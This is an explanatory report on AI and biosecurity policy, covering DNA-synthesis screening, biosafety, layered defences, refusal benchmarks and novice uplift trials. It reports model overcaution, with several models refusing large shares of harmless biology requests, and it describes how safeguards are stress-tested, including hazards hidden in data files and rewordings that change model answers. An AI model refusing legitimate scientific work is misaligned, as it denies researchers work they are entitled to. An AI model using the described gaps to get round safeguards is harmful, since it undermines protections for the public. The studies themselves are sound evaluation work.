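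Controls on every new order would still leave gaps. Gigi Gronvall, the biosecurity expert who criticised the July policy, told *Science* that many benchtop synthesizers are already in use. The November policy encourages manufacturers to buy them back but doesn't require it. Gronvall also points out that scientists can modify DNA without synthesising it from scratch. Directional guidance is a particular problem because advice on handling something already in the laboratory doesn't lead to an order.

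NIST has to write the standards and test the software and suppliers, but these duties depend on available funding, and Endy doubts that the money will arrive in time. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects the policy to create a lot of work for biosafety officers, who also have to put the July rules into practice.

### When the person asking means no harm

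Data controls and DNA screening are mainly designed to stop deliberate misuse. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* (2026) argues that policymakers have paid too little attention to accidents. AI is making advanced biological work easier to attempt, so more people will try more ambitious experiments. Most of this work will be beneficial, but the number of accidents could rise even if each experiment is no more dangerous than before.

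GovAI is especially concerned about "gray zone" actors, whose intent is benign or ambiguous but who work outside normal safety procedures or at their margins. They include hobbyists, poorly funded laboratories and newcomers. Knowing why these people ask a question does not remove the risk. The student with low results could describe the project truthfully and get accurate advice from a model. If the project involved a dangerous microbe and the student worked without proper containment, that advice could still contribute to an infection.

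An honest user may be incompetent or badly equipped, which is a serious difficulty for anyone who treats ambiguous requests purely as a problem of hidden intent. Verified access can establish that a user is honest, and a classifier can check for signs of malice, but neither shows whether the user has the necessary skill and equipment.

Laboratory accidents are well documented. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues recall that anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military facility in 1979 and killed at least 64 people, and that researchers infected at a Beijing laboratory set off a SARS outbreak in 2004. In 2014, mistakes at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention exposed dozens of staff to live anthrax. But all three happened in government laboratories with trained staff, so they show that expertise doesn't prevent accidents. They aren't evidence that AI is producing many dangerous amateurs,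 who would still have to obtain a dangerous microbe before they could release one.

GovAI proposes four measures to start with:

1. Require proof of biosafety standards before giving people access to AI models with high-risk biological capabilities, or to other controlled tools.
2. Set up a central register of accidents and near misses that involve AI and biology.
3. Have insurers, funders and investors check safety standards before they commit money.
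4. Write containment rules for automated laboratories, including conditions under which an experiment must stop for review.

Under the proposal on access, a biosafety certificate would help show whether an applicant can do the work safely, while OpenAI and Anthropic mainly ask whether the applicant is trustworthy. The proposal would exclude many hobbyists, but they might be able to qualify by taking training or joining a shared laboratory, whereas they can't easily prove good intentions.

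The measure on automated laboratories addresses the newer problem of "cloud labs", which let customers design an experiment on a computer and have machines carry it out somewhere else. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues warn that this reduces the need for hands-on skill, a lack of which has long held back people who wanted to make biological weapons. They found no uniform or mandatory rules for checking customers or experiments, and federal biosafety requirements generally don't apply to cloud labs without federal funding.

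A cloud lab could also be one of the best places for a check. It receives the whole planned experiment as instructions for its machines, so a reviewer there would see far more than an AI developer who reads a few messages. The customer can't easily leave out the important step, because the machines wouldn't perform it. But this helps only if people use cloud labs, and someone refused by one might work at home or go to a less careful competitor.

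Biosafety measures can also expose misuse, since a register or inspection may reveal unauthorised work. But they depend on participation. A hobbyist who has never heard of the register won't report a near miss, and one who fears punishment may decide not to. GovAI presents biosafety as the foundation of a layered defence and does not expect it to replace measures against deliberate attacks.

### Several layers instead of one

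The strongest objection to moving control away from conversations is that knowledge and materials are already widespread. Data restrictions can't recall published papers, and Bloomfield and colleagues don't propose to try. Physical checks apply only to people who order from a covered supplier or work in a covered laboratory. Advocates can reply that they want to limit future capabilities and that Congress could extend coverage. Both replies are fair, but neither would do much to stop an outsider who uses existing knowledge and materials today.

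Many specialists therefore want several layers of safeguards. CSIS argues that no single measure is enough because the threats are varied and keep changing. It names safeguards on AI models and oversight of DNA synthesis as two critical places to act. In *Newly created viruses are a warning*, Guerra (2026) wants layered defences built before anyone demonstrates an AI-enabled weapon, because scientists have already used AI to produce new viruses.

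The Belfer Center report has the most extensive plan. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues call relying only on prevention "unrealistic". They would screen DNA, control data, regulate laboratories and test AI models, but also prepare to detect an outbreak early, trace its origin, treat people quickly and recover. They call this "deterrence by resilience". They argue that an attacker has less to gain if the attack will probably fail to spread, even when nobody can identify the attacker or threaten retaliation.

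Deterrence doesn't prevent accidents, since a careless hobbyist isn't weighing the benefits of an attack. The later layers would still help, because a system that finds an unfamiliar virus in wastewater works the same way whether the virus came from an attack, an accident or an animal. Gronvall similarly calls DNA screening only one tool among many, and wants more money for vaccines and hospitals.

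Many of these layers don't exist yet. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues found that the United States has no working system for continuous, real-time monitoring of biological threats. The COVID-19 virus was spreading in several American cities by late January 2020, weeks before public health authorities acted. The plan Sherwood-Randall and colleagues propose would need new laws, new agencies and steady funding, and governments often lose interest in preparedness between emergencies.

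Adding layers also helps less if the same people slip through all of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of three checks misses 30% of dangerous projects. If the misses were independent, only 2.7% of projects would get past all three (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3), but if all three checks missed the same projects, 30% would. Under current US rules, the misses overlap more than they should because research review and DNA screening both depend on federal funding. A new layer would therefore add most if it reached people without federal funding, as mandatory DNA screening and disease monitoring would.

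An AI developer's safeguards also apply to people without grants, as long as they use that developer's models. This is one reason to keep some control over models' answers, and all the main layered plans would keep it. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want mandatory biosecurity tests before a powerful model is released and monitoring for misuse afterwards, in addition to the controls on data, DNA and laboratories.

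## How often filters and models misjudge ambiguous requests

Any control over a model's answers depends on separating dangerous requests from harmless ones. A filter or a model can err by letting a dangerous request through or by refusing a legitimate one (over-refusal). Screening answers makes sense only if developers can keep both errors fairly rare, and the main views on oversight first differ on whether they can. Supporters of verified access, and of controls on DNA and laboratories, are less confident.

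In 2026 several teams published biology tests that measure both how often models help dangerous people and how often they turn scientists away. Both need measuring because a model could eliminate either error by simply refusing or answering everything. The teams disagree, however, about which questions are harmless.

### Matching words in 52,000 papers

The simplest filter looks for particular words. *The Biosecurity Blind Spot* (Sharma, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested one on the titles and abstracts of 52,713 papers posted in 2024 and 2025 on bioRxiv, a website for biology research that journals have not yet reviewed. Its list of pathogens, toxins, techniques and policy terms came from the 2024 US policy and from the Australia Group, a set of countries that coordinate export controls. The filter kept the 2,361 papers (4.5%) with at least one match.

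The team then used GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI, to score the 1,000 most recent of these papers from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria: nine based on DURC categories, three on pandemic pathogens, and five that the team devised to detect operational detail. They ran the scoring three times, with the criteria in a different order each time, and flagged a paper if its average score reached 3 on any criterion. Of the 232 papers flagged (23%), 142 reached the threshold on pandemic pathogens, 114 on DURC and 53 on the team's own criteria, with some overlap.

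So GPT-4.1 rated about three quarters of the papers that contained an alarming word as being of little concern. A history of an anthrax outbreak, for instance, would match the word list. If the papers that GPT-4.1 didn't rate were similar, roughly 550 of the original 52,713, or about 1%, would be flagged.

To check the scoring, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score 500 random bioRxiv papers that the word filter had rejected and 500 papers from a site that mostly covers other sciences. The averages were 0.02 and 0.001, compared with 1.16 for the papers with matching words, so GPT-4.1 did not give high scores to all biology papers. But a second model, gpt-oss-120b, gave the same word-matched papers an average of only 0.19. GPT-4.1's three runs also agreed well enough to support tentative conclusions on only eight of the 17 criteria, and firm conclusions on none. Experts did not check the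 results on a large scale, so the 232 papers are those flagged by one model, and another model might have flagged different ones.

The check is also too small to show how much the word filter missed. Even if none of the 500 rejected papers deserved a flag, the filter could still have missed about 0.6% of the 50,000 papers it discarded, or about 300.

Flagged papers aren't necessarily dangerous either. One paper that met the threshold was a public health study of a bat coronavirus, and Sharma and colleagues stress that a flag doesn't imply negligence by the scientists or a usable capability.

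Papers also differ from requests to a chatbot. An abstract usually names the organism and uses standard terms so that colleagues can find it. A filter that looks for listed words would not flag a student who asks "My results are low, what should I change?", whatever the experiment is, but it would flag a schoolchild who asks what anthrax is. The bioRxiv results are good evidence that alarming words don't reliably indicate alarming content, but they don't provide an error rate for questions to an AI model.

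### Why the model that refuses most may not judge best

Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, gave 19 models 141 requests for help with computational work on proteins. The requests came in sets of three, with the same task but different proteins. The harmless version used a human protein. The borderline version used a protein from an organism that needs a high-containment laboratory or that the World Health Organization lists as a priority. The dual-use version used a toxin, or a protein from a select agent or an organism that needs the highest level of containment. Each model received each request five times, and three other language models classified the replies.

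The share of requests refused ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Someone who took refusal as a sign of safety would put Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model, at the top. But Kimi refused the harmless requests almost as often as the dual-use ones, so it was hardly distinguishing between them. Weidener and colleagues measured how well each model did this with Youden's *J*, a statistic that doctors use to assess diagnostic tests:

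*J* = share of dual-use requests refused − share of harmless requests refused

A model that refused every dual-use request and no harmless ones would score 1, while one that refused everything or nothing would score 0.

| Model | Refused overall | Refused, harmless | Refused, dual-use | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 0.23 |
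| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75.0% | 32.9% | 100% | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.8% | 57.9% | 87.7% | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.8% | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.13 |

Grok 4.20 has the best score in the test, although six models refused more often. A higher refusal rate can even make a model's judgment worse. Claude Opus 4.5 already refused every dual-use request, so Claude Opus 4.7 could not improve on those. Opus 4.7 also refused 23 requests that Opus 4.5 usually answered, and 21 of them were harmless.

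Anthropic's models refused about 10% of requests to predict the structure of a harmless human protein, but 84% of requests to design an enzyme. This suggests that their safeguards respond to the type of task as well as the organism's name. Responding to the type of task is more sophisticated than matching words, but not necessarily more accurate.

*J* treats every refusal of a dual-use request as correct, even though many of these requests had a plausible research purpose. A protein that binds to a toxin, for example, might lead to an antidote. Weidener and colleagues acknowledge that no independent expert judged which refusals were warranted. A virologist with verified access might regard most of Grok's "correct" refusals as over-refusals.

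They therefore calculated *J* a second way, replacing the dual-use requests with 15 they had written to be plainly harmful. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 96% of these, so its score rose from 0.13 to 0.92 and it moved from eighth place to second. Gemini is therefore either one of the best models or a mediocre one, depending on whether it should refuse a request that merely involves a dangerous organism, which is a policy question that a better statistic can't settle.

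Refusal counts also don't show how often models give partial answers. Gemini partly answered 64% of the dual-use requests, leaving things out or adding warnings. Nine of the 18 leading models refused fewer than half of these requests and partly answered at least a tenth. A partial answer could be directional guidance or a safe general explanation, and Weidener and colleagues did not examine what the partial answers would let anyone do.

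### When the wording is ordinary and the data is not

In RefusalBench, the protein's name usually gives a model some warning. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) removed most of that warning. It tested AI agents, which can open files and run software, on 107 tasks written by 14 specialists. Sixty-one were routine analyses adapted from published research, often with worrying vocabulary. The other 46 were fictional and read like normal laboratory work, but each contained a hazard that an agent could find only by analysing the attached data, such as a genetic sequence.

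Across 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it, agents refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. Nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones. Combinations that refused more routine tasks also tended to refuse more hazardous ones (the correlation was 0.91), which suggests that the same thing triggered both kinds of refusal.

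Wintermute and colleagues think the wording of the requests caused the refusals. Most refusals came from a filter that the AI company runs in front of the model, before the agent had looked at any data. With GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, while the model itself declined only 4%.

The safeguards stopped real science more often than hidden threats, partly because of how the experiment was designed. The specialists wrote the hazardous tasks to avoid obvious warning words and gave the routine ones plenty, so a filter that reacts to words was bound to do badly. The experiment is therefore strong evidence about how the filters work but weak evidence about how often they go wrong in everyday use. The routine tasks come from published papers, so a company that refuses them is stricter than scientific journals, but they are not meant to be tasks that every model must accept.

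When the team asked agents to judge whether a task was acceptable instead of carrying it out, GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly rejected between 14.5% and 19.6% of the hazardous tasks, up from 13%. Wintermute and colleagues see this as a sign that reasoning about the biology will work better than filtering words, though they call the estimates preliminary because the filters blocked so many attempts. But in one setup, GPT-5.5's own rejections also rose to 20% of the routine tasks, on top of the 40% that the filter blocked. Asking a model to think about risk seems to have made it more likely to reject tasks in general, and only slightly better at identifying hazardous ones.

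An agent that can read a sequence doesn't have to rely on the wording of a request, just as a DNA supplier doesn't. But this helps only when there is a file to examine, and the student with low results may not attach one.

### One model, three rates of over-refusal

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark developed mainly at SecureBio, found more encouraging results on over-refusal. Fifteen specialists wrote 542 questions. They considered 398 too risky to answer for the general public and thought every model should answer the other 144. Most of the 52 models tested answered more than 98% of the harmless questions. Refusal rates for the risky ones ranged from 5.6% to 96.4%.

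The most cautious models made more mistakes with harmless questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the largest share of the risky questions, 96.4%, but answered only 76.3% of the harmless ones, the lowest share in the test. The harmless questions it refused were mostly on subjects close to the boundary with risky ones, so it would seldom have refused a student asking about ordinary cell biology.

GPT-5.5's over-refusal rate varies widely across the three benchmarks. It refused 58% of the harmless requests in RefusalBench and about 44% of the routine tasks in BioSecBench-Refusal, but no more than about 2% of the harmless questions in BioTIER. This is probably because BioTIER's harmless questions tend to be short and conceptual, while requests in the other two involve designing or analysing something. Someone curious about viruses would hardly notice the safeguards, but a scientist using the model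 for laboratory projects might run into them every day. If a developer publishes only one over-refusal figure, it could make either experience look typical, depending on the benchmark used.

Weidener and colleagues and Wintermute and colleagues, who found high rates, work largely at companies involved in AI for biology. These companies have a commercial reason to notice when a model refuses scientific work. SecureBio exists to reduce biological risks. These interests may have influenced which questions each team thought worth asking, but they don't make the figures wrong.

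Earlier models from different companies also varied widely in how often they refused. *Forbidden Science* (Noever and McKee, 2025) tested four models on questions mostly about controlled substances. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 73% of them, while a Mistral model tried to answer them all. Those models are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

Even recent results go out of date quickly. In July 2026, Marshall and colleagues repeated their test on four models they had first examined only weeks earlier. Gemini 3.1 Pro now refused 73.5% of the risky questions, up from 45.5%. The refusal rate had fallen by 15 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and by 12 for Grok 4.20, and had barely changed for Claude Opus 4.8. All four models had kept the same names. In Gemini's case, at least, nearly all the refusals now came from a filter in front of the model, where there had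 been none before. All three benchmarks also predate the models the leading companies released in the autumn.

Gemini's improvement is encouraging for people who want to screen answers, because the model still answered almost all of the harmless questions. A developer can evidently make a model answer fewer risky requests without making it refuse many more harmless ones, at least when its safeguards are weak to begin with. The Claude models at the top of the table have less room for this improvement because they already refuse nearly everything risky.

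Different safeguards also miss some of the same risky requests. Most of the 52 models answered every question on one high-risk theme, which Marshall and colleagues leave unnamed for safety reasons. Only 10 of the 398 risky questions were consistently refused by every model. A user refused by one company's model therefore has a good chance of getting an answer from another company's, although the benchmark doesn't check whether the answer would be accurate or useful.

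Some developers now publish both error rates for their own models. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company's open-weight model refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones, which means it fails to comply with almost one harmless request in five. These figures are averages over all kinds of harm, so they don't show how the model handles biology.

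### Whether a second filter adds anything

Companies that build products on someone else's model can add filters of their own. Mahato (2026), in *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, examined whether these do any good or merely take credit for refusals that would have happened anyway. (The "uplift" in the title is a change in benchmark results, not in what a person can do.)

One experiment reused the requests from RefusalBench with Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic's own safeguards stopped all 47 dual-use requests and 21 of the 47 harmless ones (45%), a difference of 55 percentage points, which looks respectable. Adding a filter based on words and patterns did not change the result. Adding a different filter, which used a Gemini model as a moderator, stopped two more harmless requests and so narrowed the difference. Neither filter could have helped, because no dual-use request reached them, but anyone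 who saw only the final results would have concluded that both worked well.

Gemini 2.5 Flash was a fairer test of the filters because its own refusals didn't distinguish between the two kinds of request. The filters increased the difference by only two and six points, which could be due to chance.

An added filter can't fix over-refusal either, because it never receives the requests that the provider has already refused. Mahato found that providers refused 33% of a set of legitimate biology questions with Claude Opus 4.8 and 32% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but none with Gemini 3.5 or OpenAI's o4-mini. A university that built a teaching tool on Opus 4.8 would therefore have about a third of such questions refused, whatever settings it chose.

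One of the experimental filters screened only the model's answers, and it intervened on 98% of the legitimate questions. A related filter, which also screened the questions, depended heavily on whether an answer contained numbered steps. Most recipes and instruction manuals have numbered steps, while a dangerous hint about what to try next may be a single sentence. These failures show how output screening can end up responding to an answer's format instead of its content, but these were simple research filters, and the classifiers at OpenAI or Anthropic may not make the same mistake.

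Mahato also tested whether a language model could tell how much risky detail remained in an edited answer. This matters because a filter may remove part of an answer and show the user the rest. When the checking models scored several qualities at once, they recognised the direction of a change in only 36% to 59% of cases, far below the required 90%. They did better when they judged one quality at a time and chose from ordered categories. But the edits were artificial, and no checker qualified to verify real answers. This is a reason for some caution about any result that relies on automated grading, including OpenAI's results for safe completion.

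### Tests of ambiguity itself

Few requests in these biology benchmarks are ambiguous in the way the student's question is. RefusalBench names the protein, BioSecBench-Refusal puts the hazard in a file, and BioTIER sorts questions mainly by subject. The test by Uppaal and colleagues comes closer because it compares innocent, ambiguous and malicious wordings of the same task.

Researchers found that models often changed their behaviour when an ambiguous request was reworded without changing its meaning. A student might get a safe answer to one version of a question and an unsafe answer to another. Hazardous substances, including biological agents, were among the areas where models least often gave safe answers to all three wordings of a request.

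Uppaal and colleagues also scored usefulness from 0 to 1, with unsafe answers scoring 0. The average was 0.42, and the best model reached only 0.56. When a model answered both the innocent and the ambiguous wording safely, the ambiguous one scored only 0.04 lower. Models therefore lost most of their points in this test by saying too much, whereas several models in the biology benchmarks said too little. This is partly because companies have put special filters around biology, while this benchmark also covers areas such as fraud and harassment.

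Whether a request counts as ambiguous is itself uncertain. Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI admit that their automated classifier leans towards caution and marks some arguably dual-use requests as malicious. A developer that relied on such labels would undercount ambiguous requests and overcount malicious ones.

Aluna Labs' argument about an "oversight mismatch" depends on models mishandling ambiguous requests, which the group tested on GPT-4. It reports that the model's first answers often missed the risk and that a short review consistently fixed them. The group promised figures in a second post, but neither those figures nor the number of requests appears to be public. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so even full results would reveal little about current models. *A Theory-Grounded Red-Teaming Benchmark (GPT-5 vs Claude Opus 4.1)*, a separate comparison by the group, describes Claude as steadier in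 its refusals and GPT-5 as better at guiding the user. Aluna Labs offers the overall statistics only under licence. The group may well be right about ambiguous requests, but the evidence for it comes from other people's tests.

### When almost every question is harmless

Benchmarks contain a far higher proportion of dangerous questions than ordinary use, where they are presumably rare. Nearly three quarters of BioTIER's questions are ones that a public model should refuse, so an alarm during the test is nearly always justified. In ordinary use, a much larger share of alarms is likely to be false.

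In a hypothetical example, people ask an AI model 1,000,000 biology questions, 100 of which are dangerous. A screen catches 90% of the dangerous questions and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, which would be an excellent result on any of the benchmarks above.

- The screen catches 90 dangerous questions and misses 10.
- It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless questions, which is 9,999 false alarms.
- Of the 10,089 alarms, 90 are real, or about 0.9%.

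On BioTIER's mix of questions, more than 99% of the same screen's alarms would be correct. The second case includes so many harmless questions that even a small error rate produces many false alarms, although the screen itself is no worse.

Reducing false alarms greatly increases the share of alarms that are real. If the screen flagged only 0.1% of harmless questions, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms, and about 8% of all alarms would be real. For half to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%. Catching more of the dangerous questions would raise this share much less, because the screen misses only 10.

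The consequences depend on what happens after an alarm. If the model only refuses to answer, it turns away about 10,000 people to stop 90. Some developers might accept that, particularly if the harm could be a pandemic and most of the 10,000 can find the answer in a textbook. Suspending accounts or calling the police because of an alarm would be much harder to defend, since more than 99 in 100 of the people affected would have done nothing wrong.

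Human review, which seems the natural compromise, takes time. If a reviewer spent five minutes on each case, the 1% screen would create about 840 hours of work, and the reviewer would find one dangerous question in every 112 cases. The 0.1% screen would create about 91 hours of work, with one dangerous question in every 12 cases. Reviewers who see a hundred harmless cases in a row may also start to approve cases without much thought.

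A second automated stage could reduce the number of flagged questions before reviewers read them. Suppose it kept 90% of the real alarms from the 1% screen and dismissed 99% of the false ones. Reviewers would then see 81 dangerous questions and about 100 harmless ones, a manageable number. Sharma's team used the same basic arrangement when it put a language model after a word filter, and Anthropic's newer classifiers also work in two stages. However, the calculation assumes that the second stage detects things the first doesn't. If both flag the same alarming words, as many of the filters in BioSecBench-Refusal seemed to, the second will keep most of the first's false alarms. The 10 dangerous questions that the first stage missed never reach the second.

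Ambiguous requests are the hardest part of a reviewer's job. An expert who reads "My results are low, what should I change?" has no more information about the student's purpose than the filter had. The expert would have to read the rest of the conversation or have the model ask what the experiment is.

### What the tests leave uncounted

The most important number in the example is the 100 dangerous questions in a million, which is invented. None of these studies measures the real number. If it were 1,000, about 8% of the 1% screen's alarms would be real. If it were one, a reviewer could check 10,000 flagged cases and find nothing dangerous.

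These benchmarks also don't measure how often people word biology questions ambiguously in real use. Specialists or language models wrote most of the requests. OpenAI did test real ChatGPT prompts, but only ones related to safety, so they can't be used to estimate what share of all questions is ambiguous. That share matters because refusing ambiguous requests would affect many people if they are common, while a developer could have people review each one if they are rare.

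BioTIER also used only standalone questions in English, so its results don't cover a project spread over weeks. Its graders counted an answer as compliant if it contained the substance of what the user requested, even if it was incomplete or wrong. A missed request does harm only if the answer would have helped somebody, and neither BioTIER nor the other benchmarks tested whether the answers would have helped.

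AI companies could supply some of the missing numbers, because they hold the conversations. A company could draw a random sample of biology questions, remove the names, and ask outside specialists to sort them into harmless, ambiguous and dangerous. To estimate a rate of dangerous requests as low as one in 10,000, the company would need a very large sample, or would have to sample more heavily from the conversations most likely to be dangerous and correct for that in the estimate. Ambiguous requests would be much easier to count if they are as common as the student's question suggests. The specialists would sometimes disagree, and how often they did would be useful to know, because a filter can hardly be expected to settle cases that divide specialists.

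## Whether partial guidance gives real capability

The case for screening models' answers is much stronger if advice on what to try next can substitute for a full procedure, and weaker if the obstacles are instead materials, skill and time. Researchers have started to test this by measuring uplift, which is how much more a person can do with an AI model than with other resources.

### How researchers measure uplift

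An uplift study needs a comparison group, because novices who complete a task with a chatbot might also have completed it with a search engine. Soice and colleagues ran an early study of chatbots and biological misuse as a classroom exercise in 2023. It had no comparison group, as Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) note in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. Most later studies give some participants a model and the internet, and others the internet alone.

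Researchers also need a harmless task to stand in for the dangerous one, and a way to score it. They might count how many people complete the task, or ask experts to rate a written plan. Written plans are easier to test, but a person can write a good plan and still be unable to carry it out.

*Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that non-experts who used a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol, compared with people who used only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* described this as "almost five times more likely", which confuses odds with probability. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded (an invented figure), their odds of success would be 0.25 (20 successes to 80 failures). Multiplying by 4.7 gives odds of about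 1.2, or a success rate of 54%, which is less than three times as high. That is still a large gain, but in writing protocols rather than carrying them out.

### Large gains on a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments on eight sets of problems. Ten of them, from subjects such as English and philosophy, answered written questions. They alternated between using several leading models and using only the internet, so each person's results could be compared across the two conditions. The other 47 had science backgrounds and could program. Each usually did one long computing task, with or without models.

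Access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, an odds ratio of 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On a test of virology troubleshooting, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without. Experts who used the internet scored 22.2%, but had at most 30 minutes per question. The gain is too large to attribute to chance, but the written results come from many answers by only ten people. In the troubleshooting test, participants had to pick out correct statements, which is easier than rescuing an experiment.

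In one task, everyone received the published paper that described the method, and access to the models made no clear difference. People scored 58.2% without the models and 53.4% with them. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the paper had already given people the most useful help the models could offer. If so, someone who already has a procedure may gain little from a model's advice. But this single null result is weak evidence, because the team accidentally left out part of the instructions for the task and the models sometimes refused to help.

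In an automated analysis of the participants' answers, corrections of major errors appeared in 37 percentage points more of the answers written with models, while independent research and explanation hardly changed. Zhang and colleagues suggest that catching mistakes may explain the improvement better than supplying explanations does. Telling someone they have gone wrong is directional guidance, so this is a reason to think hints matter. However, the 37-point estimate is very imprecise, with a confidence interval from about 6 to 67 points.

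### Smaller gains in the laboratory

The first laboratory studies were very small. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory for a three-day task, which was to get harmless bacteria to produce a protein. None of them had done this kind of work before. Five used OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and the other five used only the internet.

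Three people in the model group and one in the internet group finished on the first try. After a second try, the totals were four and three. With five people in each group, either gap could easily be luck, and Romero-Severson and colleagues do not claim statistical significance.

Experts also gave brief hints to participants in both groups who got stuck, which makes the comparison between the groups somewhat less reliable. Of the four people in the internet group who had failed, two finished after a hint and another attempt. Nobody can say how much of that was due to the hint and how much to practice.

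The largest public trial is by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, to work with models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76). Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that resemble the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using low-risk materials. They had a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but no protocols and no teacher. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, from the non-profit that ran the trial, gives the success rates:

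| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a low-risk virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

Only four people in the model group and five in the internet group completed all three core tasks, so the trial found no sign of uplift on its main measure. The model group did better, though, at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. After the trial, the team pooled all the tasks in a statistical analysis and estimated that access to AI models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% credible interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so access could have made success somewhat less likely or more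 than twice as likely.

The trial had too few successes to settle the question. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to finish the core tasks. At the rates they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The result is good evidence against a huge effect in mid-2025 but only weak evidence against a modest one.

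The result surprised people who had expected a huge effect. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked biosecurity experts, virologists and people with strong forecasting records to predict the outcome (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). Hong and colleagues report the forecasts as 12% for the internet group and 27% for the model group. According to METR (2026), an AI evaluation organisation whose researcher helped run the trial, several people lowered their risk estimates somewhat after the result.

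METR warns that such a trial measures a model's ability and the user's skill together. Some participants barely used the models, and 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, though a photograph of a failing experiment might have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model. The models are also more than a year old, and no repeat of the trial with 2026 models appears to be public. Transformer quotes AISI as saying that novices in its internal studies "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a model. Some of Hong's participants succeeded without one, so judging the model's effect requires knowing how much more often AISI's novices succeeded than a comparison group.

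### A wrong hint and its cost

In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, a team from SecureBio and RAND, reanalyzed the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks from the 2025 trial. Their paper, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, is the closest thing so far to evidence on directional guidance. It concerns the DNA assembly task, in which participants had to choose from supplied materials and pick a method before doing any work by hand.

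The original analysis recorded that 56 of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials requested the right ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials and then used those. In their last attempt, only 29 people used a combination and a method that could have worked, and the models had frequently given incorrect advice. Before this finding, clumsiness or inexperience had seemed to be the main obstacle, because only 12 people succeeded.

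Among those 29, the success rate was 41%, about twice what the original figures implied. If all 60 had chosen correctly and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have finished, or 32% of the whole model group, compared with 18% of the internet group. The 32% is probably too high, because people who found the right answer despite bad advice may also have been better in the laboratory. Still, it suggests that one short, accurate recommendation without a procedure could have made a noticeable difference.

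Rodriguez and colleagues say that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions, so they expect future trials to find more uplift. This is plausible, but they have shown only that the advice has improved, and 17 of the 29 people who chose correctly still failed.

### Experience, or materials and time

One reading is that troubleshooting advice can replace much of the experience novices lack. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that people who say laboratory work can't be learned from text are lumping together very different skills. In their ranking, a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days or weeks and how to recognise common problems in weeks or months. Learning to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented takes years.

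Jia and colleagues conclude that inexperience is a weak safeguard, since the simplest routes to misuse need only basic skills. The 2025 trial partly supports this, because more than half of the internet group learned to grow human cells without a teacher. But it also shows that novices didn't need a model to learn that skill. Models would make the biggest difference on the hardest routes, where advice on what to try next normally comes from someone with years of practice. AISI reports that models are now up to 90% better than human experts at helping with troubleshooting, which suggests that their advice is good.

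Directional guidance also includes interpreting results. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, also from November, introduces a test of how well AI agents interpret raw data from 100 routine laboratory tasks. Because the test measures only the agent, a high score would show that its interpretations are sound, but not whether a novice could act on them.

The second reading is that materials, skill and time are still the main obstacles. The 2025 trial gave participants a stocked laboratory, which removed two of the obstacles that somebody working alone would face first. Even then, about 95% of the model group failed to complete the core tasks. Participants also did each task separately and never had to combine them into one project. Professional scientists seem to meet a similar limit. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes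 a report from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory.

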